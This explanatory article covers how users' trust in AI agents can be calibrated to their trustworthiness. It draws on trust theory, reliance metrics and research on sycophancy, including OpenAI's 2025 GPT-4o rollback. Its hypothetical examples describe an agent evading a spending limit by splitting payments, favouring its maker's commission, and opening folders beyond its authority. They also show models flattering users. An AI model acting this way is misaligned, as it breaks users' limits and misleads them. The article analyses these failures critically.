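# Calibrating User Trust in AI Agents

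## What do trust and trustworthiness mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf over several steps, using tools or accounts the user has given it access to. It can pay an electricity bill, for example, rather than just explain it. People who give work to an agent have to decide how far to trust it, and researchers call their trust calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness and changes with it. Most of the vocabulary for this problem predates AI agents. Organisational psychologists developed it to describe trust between colleagues, and engineers who studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators adapted it to machines.

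By late 2026, personal agents had become consumer products with millions of users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Fewer people used it regularly, with somewhat over 3 million giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

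Suppose a user gives an agent of this kind access to her email, files and payment card, and asks it to answer routine messages, organize her documents, pay bills when they are due and look for better deals. She wanted an agent because she lacks the time to do these tasks herself, so she cannot watch it all day.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the most widely used definition of trust. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A user who lets her agent sort old photographs that she has backed up elsewhere risks almost nothing, so she needs hardly any trust. She also needs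 little trust if she checks every step herself.

Trust in this sense is more than being able to predict what someone will do. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bringer of bad news. His staff can predict this, so they will not risk telling him anything. Similarly, an agent that always bought the sponsored product would be predictable, but that would not make it trustworthy.

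Trust is the user's willingness to rely on the agent, which is a state of mind. Reliance is observable behavior, such as delegating a task, accepting an output, or approving an action. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the agent that make trust in it deserved for a given task and setting. Each of the three can occur without the others, though everyday speech blurs the distinction.

A person can trust a system without relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, describes operators who trust a system and intend to use it, but don't because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it would take more effort than it saves. The user of the personal agent may be confident it could renew her library books and still renew them herself, because explaining the task would take longer.

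Reliance without trust is at least as common. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee works smoothly with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. An observer could mistake this for trust. People also rely on things they don't trust when they have no alternative. If an employer replaces the old expenses form with an agent, staff will use the agent whether or not they trust it. The number of Muse accounts is therefore weak evidence of how much people trust Muse. Some of those 10 million people may have given it nothing they would mind losing.

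People sometimes trust automation that does not deserve it. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, malfunctioned, and the crew failed to intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake. They rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

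Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, put the relation between a trusting party x and a trusted party y into a short formula:

T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))

On the right, TW_y(x) is the trustworthiness of y towards x, and B_x is what x believes about it. Trust, so understood, is a belief that can be false, either because it overestimates trustworthiness (overtrust) or because it underestimates it (undertrust). (Mayer and colleagues would call this belief perceived trustworthiness and use "trust" for the willingness that follows.) TW_y(x) includes x because trustworthiness can depend on who is trusting. A driver is equally skilled whoever the passenger is, but he may have more goodwill towards some passengers than others, and whether his principles are acceptable depends on who has to accept them. The same agent can therefore warrant different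 amounts of trust from two users, even if it is equally competent for both.

Trustworthiness also varies with the task. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario, so the scenario has to be specified first. Mayer and colleagues had already made the same point about people, arguing that the question of whether you trust someone is incomplete until you add what you trust them to do. The personal agent might deserve a lot of trust to handle receipts and very little to negotiate a lease.

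### The model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman

The 1995 paper is best known for its account of where trust comes from. It is a work of theory that draws six propositions from earlier research and offers them for testing.

People differ in their propensity to trust, a stable general readiness to trust others. This propensity matters most when they know nothing about the other party. For example, of two people who have just installed the same agent, one might give it a payment card immediately, while the other might only give it access to a calendar. Once people have evidence about the other party, their trust depends on how they judge its ability, benevolence and integrity, although propensity can still strengthen or weaken the effect of those judgments.

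Ability is the set of skills that lets a party get things done in a specific domain. It often doesn't carry over to other domains, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. In a failure of ability, the personal agent might receive a reminder about an unpaid electricity bill, mistake it for a new bill, and pay twice. The agent was working for the user and had her permission to pay bills, but it did the job badly.

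Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the trusting one, apart from any profit motive of its own. Mayer and colleagues illustrate it with a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. Suppose a user asks her agent for a cheaper internet contract, and the agent signs her up with a provider that pays the agent's maker a commission, passing over a cheaper offer it had found. Makers do have a stake in what their agents do. Zuckerberg expects Meta's agent, Muse, to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta also promised at the launch to keep users' conversations with Muse away from advertising, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. These facts give users a reason to ask whose interests Muse serves,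 though neither is evidence that it steers anyone towards anything.

Integrity means that the trusted party keeps to a set of principles, and that the trusting party finds those principles acceptable. The second condition is needed because a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would satisfy the first. For an agent, one of the most important principles is to stay within the authority it has been given. Suppose a user tells her agent to ask before spending more than $50, and it splits a $90 order into two payments of $45. She wanted the goods and the price was good, so she has no complaint about the agent's skill or loyalty, but it still broke her rule. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, has a similar fear. He says he would love the help but will not give the commercial agents access to his email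 or banking details, partly because they might go beyond his instructions.

The three factors can vary independently, and Mayer and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree. They hold that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust, but allow that some trust may survive a weakness. They leave open how the factors combine. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use a weighted sum of the three to formalise the reverse case, in which a machine estimates how far to trust a human. A weighted sum lets a surplus of one factor make up for a shortage of another, which seems wrong for an agent with a payment card. If the agent tends to evade spending limits, greater skill makes that tendency more dangerous, because the agent will find more ways around them.

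What a user lets an agent do depends on the risk she perceives in the situation as well as on her trust. According to Mayer and colleagues, she compares the two and takes the risk if her trust is greater. They define perceived risk as the possible gains and losses, apart from anything she believes about the other party. So the same user, with the same opinion of the same agent, may let it order groceries but not transfer the deposit on a flat. The paper gives no common scale for measuring trust against risk, so the comparison is better read as a sketch of the decision than as a formula.

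Finally, the outcome changes how the trusting party sees the other's ability, benevolence or integrity. If the risk turns out well, she thinks better of them and trusts the other more next time; if it goes badly, she thinks worse of them. Mayer and colleagues expect the relative importance of these factors to change over time. Integrity should matter most at the start, because a person can learn about it from third parties, whereas she needs direct dealings with the other to find evidence of benevolence towards her. Sometimes she has to make herself vulnerable before she has any such evidence, to see what the other does.

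The feedback improves trust only if the user notices the outcome and traces it to the right cause, and she may fail at either. If she never compares internet contracts, the commission costs her money but doesn't change her opinion of the agent. If she finds the cheaper offer, she still has to work out whether the agent missed it or ignored it. She might give a careless agent a better list of providers, but she would have to check every purchase a disloyal one makes.

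The model also doesn't show how much trust is right, because it includes ability, benevolence and integrity only as the trusting person perceives them. If an agent seemed excellent to its user in all three respects but deserved no trust, the model would still correctly predict that she trusts it. Whether she should trust it depends on the agent's actual ability, benevolence and integrity.

### Performance, process and purpose

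Mayer and colleagues were writing about people at work, and they limited their definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. Lee and See were writing about automation such as autopilots and process controllers. They defined trust similarly, as an attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, but they described three sources of trust in terms that suit a machine. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been so far. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

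Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. The first match is close, but the other two are looser because, as Lee and See note, automation has no intentions, though it embodies those of its designers. Process differs from integrity in that an autopilot whose algorithm suits the weather has not kept a promise to anyone. Purpose differs from benevolence in that a user may understand the designers' intentions and find that they only partly coincide with her interests. This was seldom a worry with a paper mill's controller, which the owners had bought to run the mill, but it is a serious one with a personal agent that its maker hopes will earn more per user than a social network.

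People may also consult these sources in a different order. Between people, trust often starts from observed reliability and only later becomes faith in the other's motives. But Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a high level of faith in it before they saw it perform. Someone who installs a personal agent after reading the maker's announcement is in much the same position.

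*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) says that ability carries over to AI systems reasonably well, while benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". The word "non-agentive" matters because a personal agent chooses between offers that are better for its user and offers that are better for its maker, and it can follow or evade its instructions. Whether it has anything like goodwill is disputed, and some philosophers deny that a machine can be an object of trust at all, but its conduct can still fail the user in ability, benevolence or integrity. These older terms distinguish the failures better than performance, process and purpose do.

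### From advice to action

A person using a system that only advises can still decline to follow it if it is wrong, so she mainly has to judge whether its output is correct. If the system is an agent that acts, she also has to judge whether it should have acted at all.

An example from OpenAI shows the difference between advice and action. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. If the Dot only told her that the television was cheaper, she could easily check the claim, and it would do little harm if false. But the refund request goes to the shop in her name. The Dot may be right about the price and the policy and still do something she would have forbidden, perhaps because she has already arranged with the shop to exchange the set for a larger one. To catch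 that mistake, she would have to compare the action with her plans and the permission she gave, because checking the price and policy would not reveal it.

That comparison is harder when the agent takes the initiative. OpenAI describes Dots as finding ways to help before the user asks. When the user has asked for something, she can check the result against her request. When she has not, the agent has to guess what she would want, and its guess depends on all three factors: the skill to read her situation, some priority for her interests over others', and a sense of where its authority ends. The agent's steps matter as well as the result, because it can reach a good result by opening a file it should not have opened, and she may never learn of it.

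Makers try to limit the danger by having the agent ask the user for approval. The refund request in OpenAI's example waits for approval, as do purchases through Wallet, a ChatGPT payment feature described in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). At that step the agent is an adviser again, because it proposes and the user decides. But the approval covers only the step she sees. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, Ortiz reports, and a good deal can happen between the sign-in and the request for approval.

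Requiring approval also limits what the user can learn about an agent. Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls can hinder the growth of trust, because people attribute good behaviour to the controls. With an agent, that attribution would often be correct. A user who has approved two hundred payments one at a time knows a lot about what her agent proposes, but little about what it would do with the card if it didn't need her approval.

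## How does calibrated trust differ from maximum trust?

A company that sells an AI agent can try to maximise a user's trust in the agent (T), or it can try to calibrate that trust to the agent's trustworthiness (TW). With T and TW both on a scale from 0 to 1, calibration aims to make the gap |T − TW| as small as possible.

Calibrated trust and maximum trust both call for raising a user's trust when it is lower than the agent deserves. Suppose an agent deserves a trust of 0.8 and a new user gives it 0.5. A demonstration that raises her trust to 0.8 serves both goals. If a celebrity endorsement then raises it to 0.95, her trust is closer to the maximum but no longer calibrated. If the agent deserves only 0.3, a maker who aims for calibration should want her trust to fall, even if she then cancels her subscription. That maker could also close the gap by improving the agent. A maker who only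 wants to increase trust has reason to improve the agent only as far as users will notice.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier researchers mostly tried to increase how much advice people follow, under names such as trust, acceptance and compliance. That made sense if the advice was perfect or the advisor's aim was to sell. For example, a financial advisor who earns a bonus on certain products does not want his clients to tell his good advice from his bad. Schemmer and colleagues think that designers now often build AI advisors to help the person who receives the advice. This is less certain for a personal agent whose maker earns more when people use it more.

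### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See supply the standard terms for how well trust fits a system. They plot trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis, so calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads people to misuse the system. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below it and leads people to leave a useful system unused.

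Resolution is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. Say an agent succeeds at booking trains 99% of the time and at contesting parking fines 40% of the time, and its user is about 70% confident in both. Her confidence is about right on average, but it doesn't help her decide which job to hand over.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. If a user's trust has high functional specificity, she judges her agent's handling of email separately from its handling of payments. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops when a bank redesigns its website and the agent starts making mistakes there, and recovers once the agent works properly on the site again. With low temporal specificity, only long-run changes in the agent's performance affect her trust.

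A well-calibrated person is not necessarily suspicious. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, contrary to what one would expect, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

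### Warranted trust

Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a person who trusts a model's predictions because the model has a good interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because developers with large budgets tend to produce both, but neither causes the other. If someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the person would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

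Calibration matters for personal agents mainly because agents change. A user who trusts her agent because its messages have a pleasant tone may trust it the right amount in March. If the maker replaces the underlying model in April and the agent begins to misread invoices in the same pleasant tone, she will trust it as much as before.

Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from their definition. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how trustworthy it actually is, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle, and then measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it is warranted. But trust can change in response to performance and still be poorly calibrated. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 50% and a user's confidence in it falls from 30% to 20%, her trust is still much too low.

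### The delegation threshold

Whether miscalibrated trust does any harm depends on the decisions it leads to. Suppose a user is considering whether to hand a task to her agent. The agent will succeed with probability p. Success would leave her better off by G than if she did the task herself, and failure would leave her worse off by L. Doing it herself counts as zero. The expected value of delegating is then

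pG − (1 − p)L

and delegating is worth the risk when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the delegation threshold, which depends on the stakes, not on the agent's skill. If the agent is sorting photographs she has backed up, she might gain 10 from success and lose 2 from failure. The threshold is then 2/12, or about 0.17, so even a poor agent is worth trying. If the agent is transferring the deposit on a flat, the gain might still be 10 (a few minutes saved), but the loss is 990. She should make the transfer herself unless the agent succeeds more than 99% of the time.

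Suppose G is 10 and L is 40, so the threshold is 40/50 = 0.8. Half of the user's bills are routine, and the agent handles these correctly with probability 0.95. The other half involve a dispute with the supplier, and the agent's probability of success falls to 0.70. Delegating a routine bill is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = +7.5, and delegating a disputed one is worth 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 40 = −5. If she delegates everything, she gains an average of 1.25 per bill. If she delegates only the routine bills, she gains an average of 3.75 per bill, counting the ones she handles herself as zero.

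What she will do depends on what she believes about the agent:

| Her estimate for routine bills | Her estimate for disputed bills | What she delegates | Average gain per bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Routine bills | 3.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | Routine bills | 3.75 |
| 0.825 | 0.825 | Everything | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Everything | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Nothing | 0 |

In this example, good resolution helps a user more than a correct average. A user who knows only that the agent succeeds with 82.5% of her bills delegates everything, because 0.825 is above the threshold. She ends up no better off than someone who thinks the agent almost infallible, and she loses two thirds of what she could have gained. A user who underrates the agent by ten percentage points on both kinds of bill still makes all the right decisions, because she can tell the kinds apart and her errors don't move either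 estimate across the threshold.

The last row shows undertrust. A user who puts the agent's chance of success at 0.75 for every bill does them all herself. Nothing goes wrong, so she may never discover that she gives up 7.5 on every routine bill. She would have done better by overtrusting the agent, since even delegating every bill brings in 1.25 per bill.

That ranking depends on the stakes. If a failure cost 60 instead of 40, the threshold would rise to about 0.86. Delegating everything would then lose 2.25 per bill on average, making overtrust a worse mistake than undertrust. The user who knows only the correct average would delegate nothing and miss the 3.25 per bill she could gain by delegating only the routine ones.

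A wrong decision is also more serious the further p is from the threshold. With the original stakes, delegating a bill that the agent handles correctly 79% of the time gives her an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 5 for a disputed bill. Counting both as overtrust would hide this tenfold difference.

An agent's maker might prefer maximum trust because, if it charges per task, it earns twice as much from a user who delegates every bill as from one who delegates only the routine ones. But the user who delegates only routine bills has a net gain of 375 over 100 bills, compared with 125 for the user who delegates them all.

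Resolution is only possible if the user can see something that separates the cases. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no identifiable pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, a person does best by always relying on it if it performs better than she does on average, and never relying on it if it performs worse. If the disputed bills looked exactly like the routine ones, the user could go only by the average and could get at most 1.25. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a person can reasonably trust the model on the cases where it tends to be right, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

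### Measuring reliance on advice

Most attempts to measure calibration come from experiments on advice, in which a participant usually answers a question, sees an AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this sequence.

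Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is how often people's final answers match the AI's. It measures trust maximisation, because it is highest for a person who accepts every recommendation. To detect inappropriate reliance, researchers also need to know when the AI was right. The over-reliance rate is the share of incorrect recommendations that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

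Schemmer and colleagues object that these rates mix two situations. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been talked out of the right answer, or she may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Their own measures therefore leave out the cases in which the AI merely confirms the person's initial answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which she was right and the AI was wrong:

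RAIR = (cases where she switches to the correct advice) / (cases where she was wrong and the advice was right)

RSR = (cases where she keeps her correct answer) / (cases where she was right and the advice was wrong)

Both would ideally equal 1. An invented example shows how they differ from the older rates. A participant answers 100 questions, with these results:

| Her initial answer | The AI's advice | Number of questions | What she does |
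|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer on 4 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 10 | Keeps her answer |

Her under-reliance rate is only about 6%, since she rejected 5 of the 80 correct recommendations, but she had already answered 60 of those 80 questions correctly. On the 20 where she needed the AI's help, she rejected it five times, so her RAIR is 15/20 = 0.75. Her over-reliance rate is 16/20, or 80%, but in ten of those 16 cases the AI only repeated her own mistake. In the ten cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, she switched to its answer six times, so her RSR is 4/10 = 0.4.

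Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. Reporting the two numbers separately therefore makes it harder to present a general increase in trust as better judgment. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

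### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

RAIR and RSR count every error equally, and they do not show whether a person relies on the AI too often or on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these problems. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. It compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information as well as possible to choose the recommendation with the higher expected payoff.

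The ideal decision-maker's expected payoff is the benchmark, R. The baseline is what someone would earn by always following either the AI or her own judgment, whichever is better on average. The difference between benchmark and baseline, Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues also calculate what an ideal decision-maker would earn if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but could pick the best occasions. They call this payoff Rᵐ. With B for the payoff that the real person earns, her losses are:

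reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Suppose that each of the 100 questions above is worth one point and contains enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to tell whether the participant or the AI is right. The ideal decision-maker would score 90, missing only the ten questions that both got wrong. Always following the AI would score 80, so Δ is 10. The participant scores 79. She followed the AI in 21 of the 30 cases where they disagreed, when ideally she would have followed it in 20. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 21 times would score 89. The participant's reliance loss is therefore (90 − 89)/10 = 0.1, and her discrimination loss is (89 − 79)/10 = 1. She trusted the AI about as often as she should have, but on the wrong questions, so telling her to trust it a little less would hardly help.

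Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved people's decisions, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was because they led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall depends on how well an ideal decision-maker could have done, which is hard to estimate when nearly every question is different. The main analysis used an upper bound, which could overstate how much people could gain by better judging when to follow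 the AI, but Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative approximation supported their conclusions.

In other settings, people gain little from distinguishing when to trust the AI and when not to. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' judgment. For a task like that, trusting the AI more would have been good advice.

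The names of the two losses can be misleading. A user who delegates all her bills because she knows only the agent's average success rate cannot tell which bills it is likely to get right. Yet if we extend the framework from advice to delegation, her entire loss counts as reliance loss, because someone who has to delegate every bill cannot choose which ones to delegate. The decomposition describes her behaviour, and the remedy may still be to teach her which bills the agent is likely to get right.

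### Beliefs that don't match choices

The measures above infer inappropriate trust from what people do. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge et al., 2024) also takes into account what people believe. Its definition of appropriate trust applies when a person must choose between doing a task herself and leaving it to the agent. It depends on who she believes is better at the task, who is actually better, and whom she chooses.

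A user's trust is appropriate if she believes the agent is better than she is at a task, it really is as good or better, and she chooses it. It is also appropriate if she believes she is better, she really is as good or better, and she does the task herself. She overtrusts the agent if she wrongly thinks it is better and chooses it, and undertrusts it if she wrongly thinks she is better and does the task herself. If she chooses against her belief, Mehrotra and colleagues call this inconsistency, and the outcome is good or bad depending on whether she chose the better performer.

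Without this category, a researcher who looked only at choices would misread some people. For example, a manager may delegate a report to an agent she considers worse than herself so that she can blame it if something goes wrong. If she is right about the agent, her choice looks like overtrust, but she has no false belief to correct.

The label "bad outcome" is sometimes too harsh, though. Mehrotra and colleagues mention drivers who trust an automatic gearbox to work well but shift gears by hand because they enjoy it. If the automatic performs better, their choice counts as an inconsistency with a bad outcome under the definition, even though they got what they wanted. The definition also ignores the stakes. An agent can be slightly better than its user at a task and still be a poor choice if its rare failures do much more harm than the user's.

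### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Researchers often take the simpler approach of asking people how much they trust the system. The answers can be useful, but researchers cannot tell from them whether trust is calibrated, because that also depends on how trustworthy the system is. If users' average rating rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, they may have moved from undertrust to calibrated trust or from calibrated trust to overtrust.

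*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers, selected from more than 1,000. To be included, a study had to consider people's trust in relation to what the system can do. This ruled out, for example, studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase in trust is appropriate without knowing the system's capabilities. Even a study that measures the system's accuracy has to put accuracy and trust on the same scale, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for an agent that succeeds 82% of the time.

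Trust ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they follow the right advice. Beliefs can improve with little change in behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

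One response is to measure trust, reliance and capability in comparable units. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which a player sorts puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can pass any share of the work to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. The game regularly asks players how much they trust Otto, so researchers can compare that trust with the share of work they delegate and with Otto's capability. The paper describes a plan and reports no results. Putting trust and capability on one scale makes sense, but reliance shouldn't always match them. For example, a user with a hundred routine bills and an agent that handles each correctly with probability 0.95 should delegate all of them rather than just 95.

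The methods for advice are also hard to apply to agents. According to Raees and Papangelis, all the main approaches assume that a person receives advice and then makes the final decision. To calculate RAIR for an agent that pays bills, researchers would need to know how the user would have handled each bill on her own. She would have to work that out before handing the bill over, which defeats the purpose of having the agent. Wischnewski and colleagues found studies of people delegating tasks to machines, but most concerned automated vehicles, and none of the 96 papers reported a field study. All the measures also need a standard of success, which is harder to define for choosing a holiday than for paying a bill.

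### Calibration in three parts

For an agent, the probability p that a task goes well has to cover integrity and benevolence as well as ability. Suppose the agent pays a routine bill correctly 95% of the time but, independently, oversteps its authority in one task out of five, perhaps by opening a private folder to look for an account number. The probability that a task goes well in both respects is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If the user counts either failure as a loss of 40, this is below the threshold of 0.8, and she loses an average of 2 on each bill she delegates. But she sees only that the bills get paid, so she delegates them based on an estimate of 0.95, which is accurate for the agent's ability but ignores its integrity.

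A single overall score could hide this, just as the average success rate hid the disputed bills. If she underrates the agent's ability and overrates its integrity by the same amount, her average rating is correct, but she will still recheck sums unnecessarily and give the agent access to folders it shouldn't have.

Mehrotra and colleagues argue that appropriate trust requires more than a correct belief about ability. In their experiment on estimating calories, however, they define the agent's trustworthiness as how well it performs the task. This is understandable, because researchers can look up the correct calorie count but have no such reference for loyalty or restraint. As a result, an agent could act disloyally or exceed its authority without affecting the measure, as long as its answers were good.

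Jacovi and colleagues analyse trust as a belief that a system will uphold a particular contract, meaning any explicit or implicit commitment about its behaviour. Broad trust rests on many contracts, and each needs its own evidence. A user might trust a personal agent to pay bills on time, pick the cheapest suitable offer and open only the folders she has named. These contracts correspond to ability, benevolence and integrity, and a long record of punctual payments is evidence for only the first.

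Researchers can also run the test for warranted trust on one contract at a time. They could leave an agent's skill at paying bills unchanged, make it open more folders than it should, and see whether users' trust in its restraint falls. If it doesn't, that trust was unwarranted, even if the agent pays the bills well.

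## What pushes trust above the level an agent deserves?

A user infers an agent's trustworthiness from the bills that get paid, the tone of the agent's messages, the reasons it gives, and whether it seems to be on her side. She trusts it too much when these signs improve but the agent doesn't, or when the agent gets worse but the signs stay the same. A maker can cause both without intending to, by training a model on what people like and then releasing the version they like best.

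### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users more than it should. It comes partly from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether the answer is correct and whether users like it.

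These signals conflict when the user is wrong. Suppose she believes her electricity supplier has overcharged her and asks her agent to contest the bill, but the bill is right. An honest response explains the charge and advises her to pay. An agreeable one praises her for noticing and drafts a complaint. Say the honest response earns 10 points for quality and 4 for approval, while the agreeable one earns 6 and 9. If w is the weight that training gives to approval, the total reward is

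R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The honest response scores higher at w = 0.2 (8.8 against 6.6), but the agreeable one scores higher at w = 0.5 (7.5 against 7). The scores are equal at w = 4/9, or about 0.44. Above that value, training makes the agent more likely to agree with her mistakes, even though its developers never chose to reward agreement.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On the 24th and 25th, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on the 28th. It combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal,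 which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no test that separated the new signal from the other changes, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this has not been established.

OpenAI reported that the update did well in its standard evaluations, and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a trial that compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and chose to launch because of the positive signals from users. User approval had helped to cause the fault during training, so it was a poor check for that fault before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with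 ChatGPT change over time.

### What flattery does to trust

Users may approve of agreement without trusting an agreeable model more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The AI either endorsed what the participant had done or disapproved of it.

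In the live conversations, people who got the endorsing AI became about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their trust in the AI's performance was also 8% higher than in the other group, and their moral trust was 9% higher. The moral trust scale, printed in full in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, includes items on truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. Flattery therefore raised people's overall rating of the AI on integrity and benevolence, the qualities most obviously missing in an adviser who endorses everything. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair, about as often as other participants described the disapproving one that way.

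These effects are modest, and their cause is unclear. The other AI in the comparison always disapproved, so participants may have penalised criticism rather than rewarded flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral responses as approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be agreeable, one more strongly than the other. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, trust in the objective version averaged 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the default. Neither of the agreeable versions earned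 significantly more trust than the default.

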